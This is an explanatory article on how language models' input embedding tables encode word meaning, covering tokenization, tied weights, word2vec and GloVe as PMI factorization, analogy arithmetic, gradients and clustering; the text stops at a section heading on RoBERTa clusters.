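# Word Meaning in the Input Embedding Layer of Language Models

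## The input embedding layer and the parts of word meaning

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes with numbers, so it first has to turn the text into numbers. It cuts the text into small units and looks up each unit in a table that has one row of numbers per unit. This table is the input embedding layer. Training sets the numbers in the table together with all the other numbers in the model. After training, a unit has the same row whatever text it appears in.

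The rest of the model then changes those numbers according to context. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) describes two possibilities for where word meaning comes in. The rows could already be rich in information about meaning, or they could be little more than placeholders, with the model representing meaning only once it combines a word with its neighbours. Most research on word meaning in the input layer bears on which of these is true.

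### From text to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The sentence "The dog saw the cat" becomes five tokens, each a whole word: "The", "dog", "saw", "the" and "cat". "The" and "the" are different tokens because most tokenizers go by the exact characters. Many also treat the space before a word as part of the token, so "dog" at the start of a text differs from "dog" in the middle of one. Grindrod and Grindrod found that the single dictionary word "dog" has several entries, including "Dog", "DOG" and "dog", in the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a model that Facebook released in 2019 and that researchers still often study.

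RoBERTa's vocabulary is built automatically by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces such as "ologists" or "ville", which complicate any claim about the meaning of a row in the embedding layer.

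### The embedding matrix

Write *V* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *d* for the count of numbers that each token gets. The embedding matrix **E** then has *V* rows and *d* columns, and the input vector of a token is its row. Here is a toy matrix with *V* = 5 and *d* = 3, with invented values:

| Token number | Token | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 1 | −2 | 0 |
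| 2 | dog | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | saw | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | the | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | cat | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To get the input vector for "dog", the model copies row 2, which is (2, 1, 2). A multiplication gives the same answer. Represent "dog" by a one-hot vector, a list of *V* numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Multiply it by **E**, one column at a time:

- Dimension 1: 0×1 + 1×2 + 0×(−2) + 0×2 + 0×1 = 2
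- Dimension 2: 0×(−2) + 1×1 + 0×2 + 0×(−4) + 0×2 = 1
- Dimension 3: 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×1 + 0×0 + 0×2 = 2

The zeros remove every row except the second. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) proves that for any matrix and any token *i*, each column's sum keeps only the entry from row *i*. Programmers still use the lookup because it avoids unnecessary arithmetic. For five tokens in a model the size of RoBERTa-base, the matrix multiplication would take about 193 million individual multiplications to retrieve 3,840 numbers.

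The equivalence is still useful because it shows that the table is an ordinary layer of trainable weights. It also shows that any similarity between words at this layer must come from the rows of **E**. The one-hot vectors can't supply it, because those for "dog" and "cat" are exactly as far apart as those for "dog" and "the". The token numbers can't supply it either. As Quigley notes, they are labels, and token 4 is not twice token 2 in any sense.

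Real tables are much larger. RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard RoBERTa models, has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of 163,840 and a width of 7,168, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Its table therefore has 1.17 billion numbers, only about 0.04 percent of the model's 2.8 trillion. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same vocabulary size for the model's November successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

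Vocabularies have grown substantially. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 50,257 rows for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 201,088 for its gpt-oss-20b (2025). Meta's Llama family grew from 32,000 rows in Llama 2 to 202,048 in Llama 4. A larger vocabulary can give more whole words their own rows, which should make newer models somewhat easier to study word by word.

### Layer 0 and hidden states

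"The dog saw the cat" and "The cat saw the dog" retrieve the same five rows, so the model needs another source of information about word order. Designs differ on where they add it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its descendant RoBERTa have a second table with one row for each position in the text. They add the position's row to the token's input vector, so the vector for "cat" in fifth place is slightly different from the one for "cat" in second place.

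Most recent models add position information inside attention, the operation that moves information between places in the text, and leave the input vector unchanged. The usual method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the result depends on how far apart two tokens are. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes a recent trend towards using RoPE in attention layers that cover only nearby text and no position signal in those that cover all of it. Kimi K3 uses no position signal in any layer. Word order still affects such a model because each token can receive information only from the tokens before it.

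Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks, and layer 0 is the representation that enters the first block, before any attention. In a model with RoPE, layer 0 is normally the input vector, perhaps rescaled, so studying layer 0 amounts to studying the embedding table. In BERT and RoBERTa, layer 0 also contains the position, so studying it differs a little from studying the table. A few new models differ more. Raschka lists a November 2026 model from the Chinese company Meituan that has extra lookup tables for n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent tokens. Those tables hold about 135 billion parameters. An n-gram lookup depends on some of a token's neighbours, so not everything the model retrieves for a token comes from that token's own row.

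Inside the first block, attention computes how much weight each position gives to the others and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector there. A small network then processes each position separately. The resulting vector is a hidden state, and each later block computes new hidden states from those of the previous block. After the first of RoBERTa-base's 12 blocks, the vector at "saw" can already contain information about "dog", which helps identify "saw" as the past tense of "see" rather than the tool. RoBERTa can use words on either side for this, while models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, can use only the words that came before.

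### The output matrix and tied weights

At the end of the model, a second matrix, often called the unembedding matrix, turns the last hidden state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The model then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. The unembedding matrix has the same dimensions as **E** with rows and columns swapped, so a model can use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a design called tied weights.

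Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "The dog saw the" and its last hidden state is (0, 2, 2). With tied weights, the model scores each candidate for the next word by multiplying this vector entry by entry with the candidate's row in the toy table and adding the products. "Cat" scores 8, "dog" and "saw" score 6 each, "The" gets −4 and "the" gets −8. The row (1, 2, 2) thus represents "cat" when the word is an input and also determines when the model will predict it.

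*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to two 2017 papers, which found that it improved prediction and saved parameters in an older type of network. GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Google's Gemma all adopted it. The saving matters most in small models. In Pythia-70M, a research model with separate matrices, the two matrices make up over 73 percent of the parameters, compared with about 9 percent in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Models with many billions of parameters more often keep the matrices separate, as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in versions up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate from 8 billion up.

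Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied matrix resembles the output matrix of a comparable untied model more than that model's input matrix. So some of the word meaning that researchers find in RoBERTa's tied table may be there because it helps the model choose words, whether or not the first block uses it.

### Word types, occurrences and older word vectors

A word type is a word as a dictionary item, and an occurrence is one use of it in a particular text. "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" contains two occurrences of the type "dog". Each input vector belongs to a type, or more exactly to a token, while each hidden state belongs to an occurrence. The model retrieves the same row for "saw" in "She sharpened the saw" as in "The dog saw the cat", and only the blocks above can separate the two uses. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline,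 2025) treats this as an advantage. The table consists of fixed weights, while hidden states are computed for each input, so a relation between two rows is present whatever the model is processing.

Types and tokens do not correspond one to one, which limits what researchers can test. Grindrod and Grindrod wanted to compare RoBERTa's rows with a published list of ratings for 37,058 English words. They could assign a rating to only 12,334 tokens, partly because they chose to rate just one of the several entries for a word like "dog".

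Input vectors also differ from static word embeddings, the word vectors that programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce. Those programs learn vectors directly from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, and no transformer processes the vectors afterwards. A language model's input vectors are trained jointly with the transformer blocks that process them, so they need only contain what those blocks cannot better supply themselves. The terminology can be confusing because Grindrod and Grindrod, among others, call input vectors "static embeddings" too. Quigley's experiments use GloVe and word2vec, so they show what a word vector can hold, but their results do not automatically apply to a language model's input vectors.

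### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors **u** and **v** it is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

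The numerator for "dog" (2, 1, 2) and "cat" (1, 2, 2) in the toy table is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For "dog" and "saw", the numerator is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. "The" and "the" have a cosine of exactly 1 even though one vector is twice as long as the other. Cosine ignores length, so it doesn't capture any information that a model stores in the length of a row.

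A cosine is also best judged against the cosines of randomly chosen pairs from the same table. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, but the rows of a trained table may not be spread evenly. If they all point partly in the same direction, even unrelated words will have cosines well above 0.

### What counts as word meaning

Lexical semantics is the study of word meanings and the relations between them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes the main parts of word meaning, several of which need different tests.

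Similarity and relatedness are easy to confuse. "Dog" and "cat" are similar because they name the same kind of thing, and one can often replace the other in a sentence. "Coffee" and "cup" are related because they belong to the same situations. Psychologists call relations based on a shared category taxonomic and those based on a shared situation thematic. Grindrod and Grindrod found groups of both kinds in RoBERTa's embedding table, one of body parts ("legs", "knee", "neck") and one that includes "medication" and "bacteria". Either relation can give two words a high cosine, so the cosine alone is not enough to tell which relation they have.

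Synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", have nearly the same meaning. Antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", are opposites on one scale but agree on almost everything else. Both words describe temperature, and both fit "The soup is too ...". The vectors of antonyms may well lie close together, so closeness is a poor test of synonymy. Category membership is asymmetric, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, whereas the cosine between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions. Researchers therefore need to test more than closeness to find out whether the table encodes the category.

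Connotation is the feeling or attitude that a word carries. "Slender" and "scrawny" can describe the same body, but only "slender" is a compliment. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on many scales, such as soft to hard or kind to cruel. As Kozlowski and colleagues recount, the answers largely reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Valence, the pleasantness of a word, is close to evaluation. Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. On a scale from 1 to 5, "bicycle" scores 4.89 and "justice" scores 1.45.

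Finally, many words have multiple senses. A "mouse" can be a rodent or a device for moving a cursor. The embedding table has one row for all of a token's senses, so it looks less suited to this part of word meaning than to any other.

A row can also hold information that is not meaning in this sense:

- **Spelling.** "The" and "the" differ by a capital letter, and "running" and "ceiling" share an ending.
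- **Grammatical class.** "Dog" and "justice" are both nouns and have little else in common.
- **Frequency.** "Dog" is far more common in text than "dachshund", though every dachshund is a dog.
- **Facts about the world.** "Obama" and "Putin" both name people who have been presidents.

Grammatical form, word frequency and facts about the world all overlap with meaning, so a test aimed at one can pick up another. One group in RoBERTa's table has "destroyed", "arrested", "attacked", "defeated" and "detained" near its centre. These words are all unpleasant and all verbs in "-ed", and a researcher cannot tell from the group alone how much each of these facts contributed. Frequency is just as hard to separate from meaning, because the words that children learn early also tend to be common. Grindrod and Grindrod observe that when politicians' names group together, this arguably reflects who those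 people are rather than what their names mean, but they concede that the distinction between facts about the world and meaning is unclear in models of this kind.

Research on these questions often uses feature norms and probes. A feature norm is a dataset in which people list or rate the properties of words, like the concreteness scores above. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from a vector, such as a word's concreteness from its row, and then test on words left out of training. If the probe predicts the property well, the information is available in the row, but this doesn't show that the language model uses it.

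## How training puts word meaning into the input vectors

Before training, every row of the embedding matrix holds random numbers, and "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "the". Training adjusts these numbers only to make the model predict text better, and never gives it definitions or lists of synonyms. Word meaning can get into the rows because meaning affects which words appear together.

### The distributional hypothesis

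The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that patterns of use reveal meaning, an idea linguists now call the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*). *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) treats the distributional hypothesis as the principle behind word-vector programs.

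The words around a word show which other words could replace it, but those words may not mean the same thing. For example, most people who had never seen the word "dachshund" could guess that it is a dog from the sentences "The dachshund barked at the postman" and "She walked her dachshund before breakfast." But they couldn't tell from these sentences how a dachshund differs from a terrier, because "terrier" fits both equally well.

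### Word2vec and GloVe

Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, turns the hypothesis into a training task. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, keeps two vectors for each word. The word vector **w** represents it at the centre of a short window of text, and the context vector **c** represents it as a neighbour of some other word. As *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes, the task is to tell real neighbours from words drawn at random. For each real pair, the program draws *k* random words with context vectors **n**₁ to **n**ₖ, and adjusts the vectors to increase

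log σ(**w** · **c**) + log σ(−**w** · **n**₁) + … + log σ(−**w** · **n**ₖ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The first term pulls **w** towards the context vector of the real neighbour, and the others push it away from the context vectors of the random words. According to *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016), the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, which gives rarer words a somewhat larger share than their frequency alone would.

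In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. Let P(w,c) be the probability that a neighbouring pair taken from the text consists of word *w* and context *c*, and let P(w) and P(c) be their separate probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that the random words follow plain frequency. Writing x for **w** · **c**, the pair then contributes on average

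P(w,c) log σ(x) + k P(w) P(c) log σ(−x)

This is greatest where its derivative is zero, that is, where P(w,c) (1 − σ(x)) = k P(w) P(c) σ(x). Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, the solution is

**w** · **c** = log [P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It is positive when the two words appear together more often than chance predicts, zero when they appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. So word2vec factorizes a matrix of PMI values shifted by log *k*. It fits two smaller matrices whose product approximates this matrix, without ever constructing the matrix itself.

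GloVe, which Stanford researchers published in 2014, starts from the counts themselves. With X for the number of times that *w* and *c* occur together, it minimizes the sum, over all pairs that occur at least once, of

f(X) (**w** · **c** + b_w + b_c − log X)²

The function f gives rare pairs less weight and caps the weight of common ones. The terms b_w and b_c are single trainable numbers for the word and the context. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites an earlier finding that these numbers closely follow the logarithm of word frequency. Subtracting the log frequencies of the word and context from the log of their co-occurrence count leaves their PMI plus a constant, so GloVe factorizes nearly the same matrix as word2vec.

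### From counts to vectors

Suppose that four words have three possible neighbours in a small body of text, with these invented counts:

| | throne | he | she | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| queen | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| man | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| woman | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 150 | 400 |

"King" with "throne" makes up 40 of the 400 pairs, a probability of 0.1. If the two were independent, the probability would be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The ratio is 1.6, and its logarithm to base 2 is 0.68. The same steps for every cell give the PMI table:

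| | throne | he | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| queen | 0.68 | −0.91 | 0.09 |
| man | −1.32 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| woman | −1.32 | −0.32 | 0.68 |

With one random word per real pair, log *k* is zero, and the products **w** · **c** should match the PMI. The table uses base-2 logarithms; the natural logarithms in the formula above would make every entry 0.69 times as large but leave the cosines unchanged. If the three context vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the products match the PMI when each word's vector is its row of the table. The cosine of "king" and "queen" is 0.23 and that of "man" and "woman" is 0.57, while "king" has a cosine of −0.31 with "man" and −0.89 with "woman". The table has no column for "king" or "queen", so their cosine doesn't depend on whether any sentence mentions both.

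Rotating all the word and context vectors together would leave every dot product unchanged. The training objective therefore doesn't tie meaning to any single dimension, and researchers who look for meaning in word vectors mostly look for directions instead.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of contexts, but word vectors have only a few hundred dimensions, so they cannot copy the rows of the PMI matrix. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) points out that Levy and Goldberg assumed enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI exactly. Karkada and colleagues note that practical models never have enough dimensions to do this, which leaves open what information word2vec keeps.

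Word2vec's vectors differ from those given by the least-squares approximation to the PMI matrix. Karkada and colleagues compared the two on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. On MEN, a set of word pairs that people have rated for relatedness, cosine similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.74 for word2vec and only 0.45 for least squares. Least squares does worse because the PMI of pairs that almost never occur together goes towards minus infinity, and it uses much of its capacity to fit those pairs.

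The researchers then replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve, and found that it factorizes a different matrix:

M(w,c) = [P(w,c) − P(w) P(c)] / ½ [P(w,c) + P(w) P(c)]

When two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts, this behaves like PMI, but it can't fall below −2. Vectors from this matrix scored 0.76 on MEN, slightly above word2vec. According to the solution, training also picks up one pattern of co-occurrence at a time, starting with the strongest. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the strongest pattern were people's names. The next patterns were closest to words for government and then geography, and by around the hundredth pattern the closest words had no evident theme. So a word's vector captures its broad topic early, and finer distinctions only later, if dimensions remain for them.

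### Analogies as arithmetic

Word2vec became famous for vector arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". In the toy table, the result is exactly the row for "queen". The first entry is 0.68 + 1.32 − 1.32 = 0.68, and the other two are −0.91 and 0.09.

The arithmetic works because going from "man" to "woman" and going from "king" to "queen" both halve the count for "he" and double the count for "she". Base-2 logarithms turn halving into subtracting 1 and doubling into adding 1, so both steps add the vector (0, −1, 1). In general, the arithmetic works only if, for every context, the ratio of its probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman".

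Several theories start from such a condition. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) states conditions under which an analogy holds exactly, including that a variant of PMI has the same value within each pair. *Analogies Explained* (2019) bases its proof on paraphrase, where one word can stand in for several others taken together, and derives error terms for imperfect paraphrases. These conditions don't explain why language would meet them. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues offer a reason in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute multiplies the probability of a context by its own factor, regardless of the word's other attributes. Taking the logarithm turns these factors into terms in a sum, so a word's PMI row is a common base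 plus one vector for each attribute.

The toy table has this form. Measured from the average of the four rows, "king" is **r** + **g**, "queen" is **r** − **g**, "man" is −**r** + **g** and "woman" is −**r** − **g**, where **r** = (1, −0.29, −0.29) stands for royalty and **g** = (0, 0.5, −0.5) for gender. The four words therefore form a parallelogram, and "king" − "man" + "woman" equals "queen" exactly.

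The patterns in the PMI matrix of real text vary widely in strength. Korchinski and colleagues use this fact to object to an older theory in which word meanings are spread evenly in every direction of a semantic space, because all the patterns would then be equally strong. Researchers had also found, surprisingly, that "king" and "queen" still complete the analogy after every sentence containing both words of such a pair is removed. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the matching entries from Wikipedia's PMI matrix and saw little loss of accuracy. Their account explains this result, because if gender affects how thousands of words combine with thousands of contexts, a few missing entries make little difference.

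Real words are less regular. The same researchers mention that words with several senses, such as "bank", do not fit a single list of attributes, and that some attributes are hierarchical. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between paired vectors, such as "went" minus "going", behaves like a shared step plus random noise. Most of the shared step comes from a few strong patterns of co-occurrence. Adding dimensions captures more of the shared step at first, but later adds mainly noise.

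### Weaknesses of analogy tests

The standard test has 19,544 questions in 14 families. In experiments by Karkada and colleagues, word2vec answered 68.0 percent correctly and the least-squares PMI vectors answered 8.4 percent correctly. The test clearly separates good vectors from bad ones, but it is less clear what we can conclude about word meaning from a high score. Some families test grammar, such as "hand" to "hands", and others test countries and their capitals. An embedding table could score well while containing little information about synonyms or categories.

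Scoring is also a problem because an answer counts as correct whenever the right word is the nearest one, however far away it is. Karkada and colleagues give the example of Japan + Paris − France. As the number of dimensions increases, the result can move further from "Tokyo" without lowering the score, because the competing words have moved away too.

Most programs also exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. If "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, then king − man + woman remains close to "king". With "king" excluded, the program returns the word nearest to it, which may well be "queen". The correct answer would then show only that "king" and "queen" are close. To show that a table encodes gender as a consistent step, researchers need to compare the steps across many word pairs.

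### How one row changes inside a transformer

A left-to-right transformer predicts the next token at each position, without a count table or a fixed window of neighbours. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each number in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the loss.

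For the embedding matrix the gradient takes a simple form. Let **g**ₜ be the gradient with respect to the input vector at position *t*, in other words the error signal that arrives there. The lookup only copies a row, so, as Quigley proves,

gradient for row *k* = the sum of **g**ₜ over all positions *t* where the token is *k*

Suppose the text is "The dog saw the dog" and the signals at the two positions of "dog" are (0.1, −0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0, −0.1). The gradient for the "dog" row is their sum, (0.4, −0.2, −0.1). With a step size of 0.1, that row in the earlier toy matrix goes from (2, 1, 2) to (1.96, 1.02, 2.01). "Cat" does not occur in the text, so the gradient for its row is zero. A token that rarely occurs in training receives few signals.

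What the error signal contains matters more for meaning. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, write it out for an older type of network. For a single prediction it is

**g**ₜ = **J**ᵀ (Σ p(v) **u**ᵥ − **u**_next)

**u**ᵥ is the output row of token *v*, p(v) is the model's probability for *v*, and **u**_next is the output row of the token that came next. The bracket is the average of the output rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus **u**_next. The matrix **J** holds the derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the input vector, and multiplying the bracket by its transpose gives the gradient for the input vector. In a left-to-right transformer, **g**ₜ is the sum of such terms from position *t* and every later position that depends on it through attention. Training subtracts the gradient, so the input row moves in a direction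 that brings those hidden states closer to the output rows of the tokens that followed.

"Dog" and "cat" both come before "slept", "ate" and "ran away". When their rows are already similar and the surrounding text matches, the bracket and **J** are nearly the same for both words, so the two rows receive nearly the same update. When "barked" follows "dog" and "purred" follows "cat", the updates differ and move the rows apart. If two tokens occurred in exactly the same surroundings, the loss would depend on each row in the same way, so training would adjust both rows to minimize the same function.

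That favours similar rows but doesn't guarantee them, because the loss may have several minima and the rows start from different random points. Lopardo and colleagues measured how far rows move during training in OLMo-1B, an open research model, using a version with separate input and output matrices. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine between a row and its own random start was 0.56 in the output matrix and 0.87 in the input matrix. Suppose that by then two words had learned exactly the same change, at right angles to their unrelated starting vectors. Their input rows would have a cosine of only about 1 − 0.87² = 0.24. Rows in a separate input matrix can therefore have low cosines even when training has changed them in similar ways.

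Theory for transformers is less complete than for word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorization approach to next-token prediction and finds that concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics. It uses a simplified model that learns each context's vector freely instead of computing it from input rows, so the result applies more directly to the output matrix than to the input table.

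### Two sources of updates in a tied table

In a model with tied weights, the same row is also used to predict the token, and Press and Wolf give the gradient for this role. If **h** is the last hidden state and p(k) is the probability the model gives to token *k*, the gradient for row *k* is (p(k) − 1) **h** if *k* is the next token and p(k) **h** otherwise. Training subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which moves the correct token's row towards **h** and every other row away from it, in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave that token. This role updates every row in the vocabulary at every position, whereas the input role updates only the rows of tokens that are present.

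A tied row has to serve as both input and output, and in a left-to-right model these two roles also rely on different text. The row helps to predict what comes after the token when used as input, and helps to predict the token from what came before when used as output. "A" and "an" follow much the same words, which favours similar rows for output, but they come before different words, which favours distinct rows for input.

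Press and Wolf found that a tied matrix is more like a separate output matrix than a separate input matrix. They calculated the similarity of every pair of words in each matrix and compared the results. In the larger of their two networks, the similarities in the tied matrix had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the output matrix and 0.45 with those in the input matrix. In a small network trained on Wikipedia text, the correlation with human ratings from the MEN dataset was 0.50 for both output and tied rows but only 0.26 for separate input rows. These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced, but the result is a reason for caution about RoBERTa. Its table is tied, and a separate input table might match human judgements less well.

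Lopardo and colleagues used the best-fitting linear map to align the embedding matrices of tied and untied OLMo-1B transformers. The average cosine between corresponding rows was 0.72 for the tied matrix and the untied model's output matrix, and 0.53 for the tied matrix and the untied model's input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, but the tied matrix was also closer to the output matrix in a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia, at 0.64 against 0.51. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied model, the matrix's use in the output layer contributed about 70 percent of the total gradient size.

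To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, the researchers trained one model as usual and another with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to a separate input matrix was 0.216 in the first model and 0.222 in the second, while its similarity to the output matrix was 0.384 in the first and 0.369 in the second. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny for a fivefold increase, and each model was trained only once. Gradient size seems to explain only part of the resemblance.

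Tying may also disadvantage the first blocks. Lopardo and colleagues trained a simple translator to turn the vectors at each depth into the model's final predictions. At the input layer, the translated predictions were about 9.2 bits away from the final ones in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. They caution that later layers may make up for the difference. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that tokens cluster by how they are written in both tied and untied models, so tying does not explain everything unusual in these tables.

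### Antonyms and facts about the world

If a word's row depends on the contexts the word appears in, antonyms should lie close together, because words such as "hot" and "cold" can nearly always replace each other without making a sentence ungrammatical. Press and Wolf expect interchangeable words to have similar output rows, and words can be interchangeable without having similar meanings. Context words such as "ice" and "steam" do distinguish "hot" from "cold", so their rows may still differ clearly along some direction even when their cosine similarity is high.

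The same experiments provide some indirect evidence of this. Word2vec's input vectors had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's ratings on SimLex-999, where opposites were rated low for similarity, compared with 0.66 on MEN, where people rated relatedness. Such a gap would be expected if opposites have similar vectors, but the two tests also use different words and instructions, so opposites may account for only part of it.

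Facts about the world should get into the rows the same way meaning does. "A bachelor is an unmarried man" is true by definition, unlike "Paris is the capital of France", but both sentences produce error signals, and the gradient adds these up in the same way. Geography and history also affect which words occur together. Barenholtz points out that places in the same region tend to share words for language, culture and weather, and that texts describe historical figures in the vocabulary of their era.

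The names of the months show how thoroughly the two can mix. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word vectors trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle, in calendar order. They then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics, and the circle remained. Words such as "ski" occur more with "December", and words such as "beach" and "hurricane" more with "August", and these differences were enough to keep the months in order. The order of the months is part of their dictionary meaning, but here the vectors got it from words about weather and seasonal activities.

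## Clusters of related words and the question of a stored lexicon

Training tends to give similar rows in the embedding matrix to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Researchers can look for this by finding rows that lie close together and reading their tokens. This requires no labels or further training, but a person has to judge what the tokens have in common.

### Nearest neighbours

A researcher finds a token's nearest neighbours by calculating the cosine between its row and every other row, then listing the tokens with the highest values. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, did this for "horse" in BERT. The closest token was "horses" at 0.68, then "dog" at 0.43, "cattle" at 0.38 and "cow" at 0.37. "Bike" was also in the top ten, presumably because people ride both.

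Every token has nearest neighbours, so a few hand-picked lists of good matches prove little. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, sampled tokens from GPT-2 medium at random, with mixed results. The neighbours of "Nissan" were other car makers, and those of "police" included "cops" and "NYPD". But "Z" was close to "ze", "zag" and "zipper", which share only a letter with it, and "conspiring" was close to "plotting" but also to fragments such as "suspic" and "theless".

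The researchers also took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many independent directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation among them. The count was 599 for "Nissan" and 619 for "conspiring", compared with about 605 for a random vector. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, though the researchers judged this by eye.

The cosines are hard to interpret. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, gives an average cosine of 0.415 for pairs of words in BERT-base, which is higher than eight of the ten values in the list for "horse". Either "horse" is unusually far from most words or the two researchers prepared the embedding table differently. Either way, the evidence that "cow" is close to "horse" is its rank in the list, since its cosine of 0.37 is below that average. In newer models, 0.37 would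 be unusually high. *LLaCO* (2026) measured eight of them, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030. In these models, most pairs of tokens are almost at right angles, and a typical token has only a few close neighbours.

### How k-means clustering works

Neighbour lists cover one token at a time, while k-means clustering divides the whole table into *k* groups, a number the researcher chooses. The program starts with *k* points, often randomly chosen rows. It assigns every row to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its assigned rows, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each final group is a cluster, and the average of its rows is its centroid.

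In the toy table from earlier, with *k* = 2 and starting points at "dog" and "The", "cat" joins "dog" and "the" joins "The". The word "saw" also joins "dog", because its squared distance is 18 from "dog" and 26 from "The". With *k* = 3 and a third starting point at "saw", that word gets its own cluster. The vectors are the same in both cases, so two words sharing a cluster means little unless the reader knows *k*.

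The effect is just as visible in real tables. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) clustered the output matrix of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model. With 50 clusters, one contained three-digit numbers. With 1,000 clusters, one contained economic terms, and with 5,000, one contained "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

Standard k-means uses straight-line distance, so both the length and the direction of a row matter. *FlashHead* (2026), a method for speeding up a model's output layer, instead uses spherical k-means, a variant based on cosine, to divide the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.2 into 8,016 clusters. The random starting points can also affect the result, but in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that many clusters of GPT tokens came out much the same from different starting points. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they described the clusters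 as mostly coherent or semi-coherent in meaning.

### 200 clusters in RoBERTa

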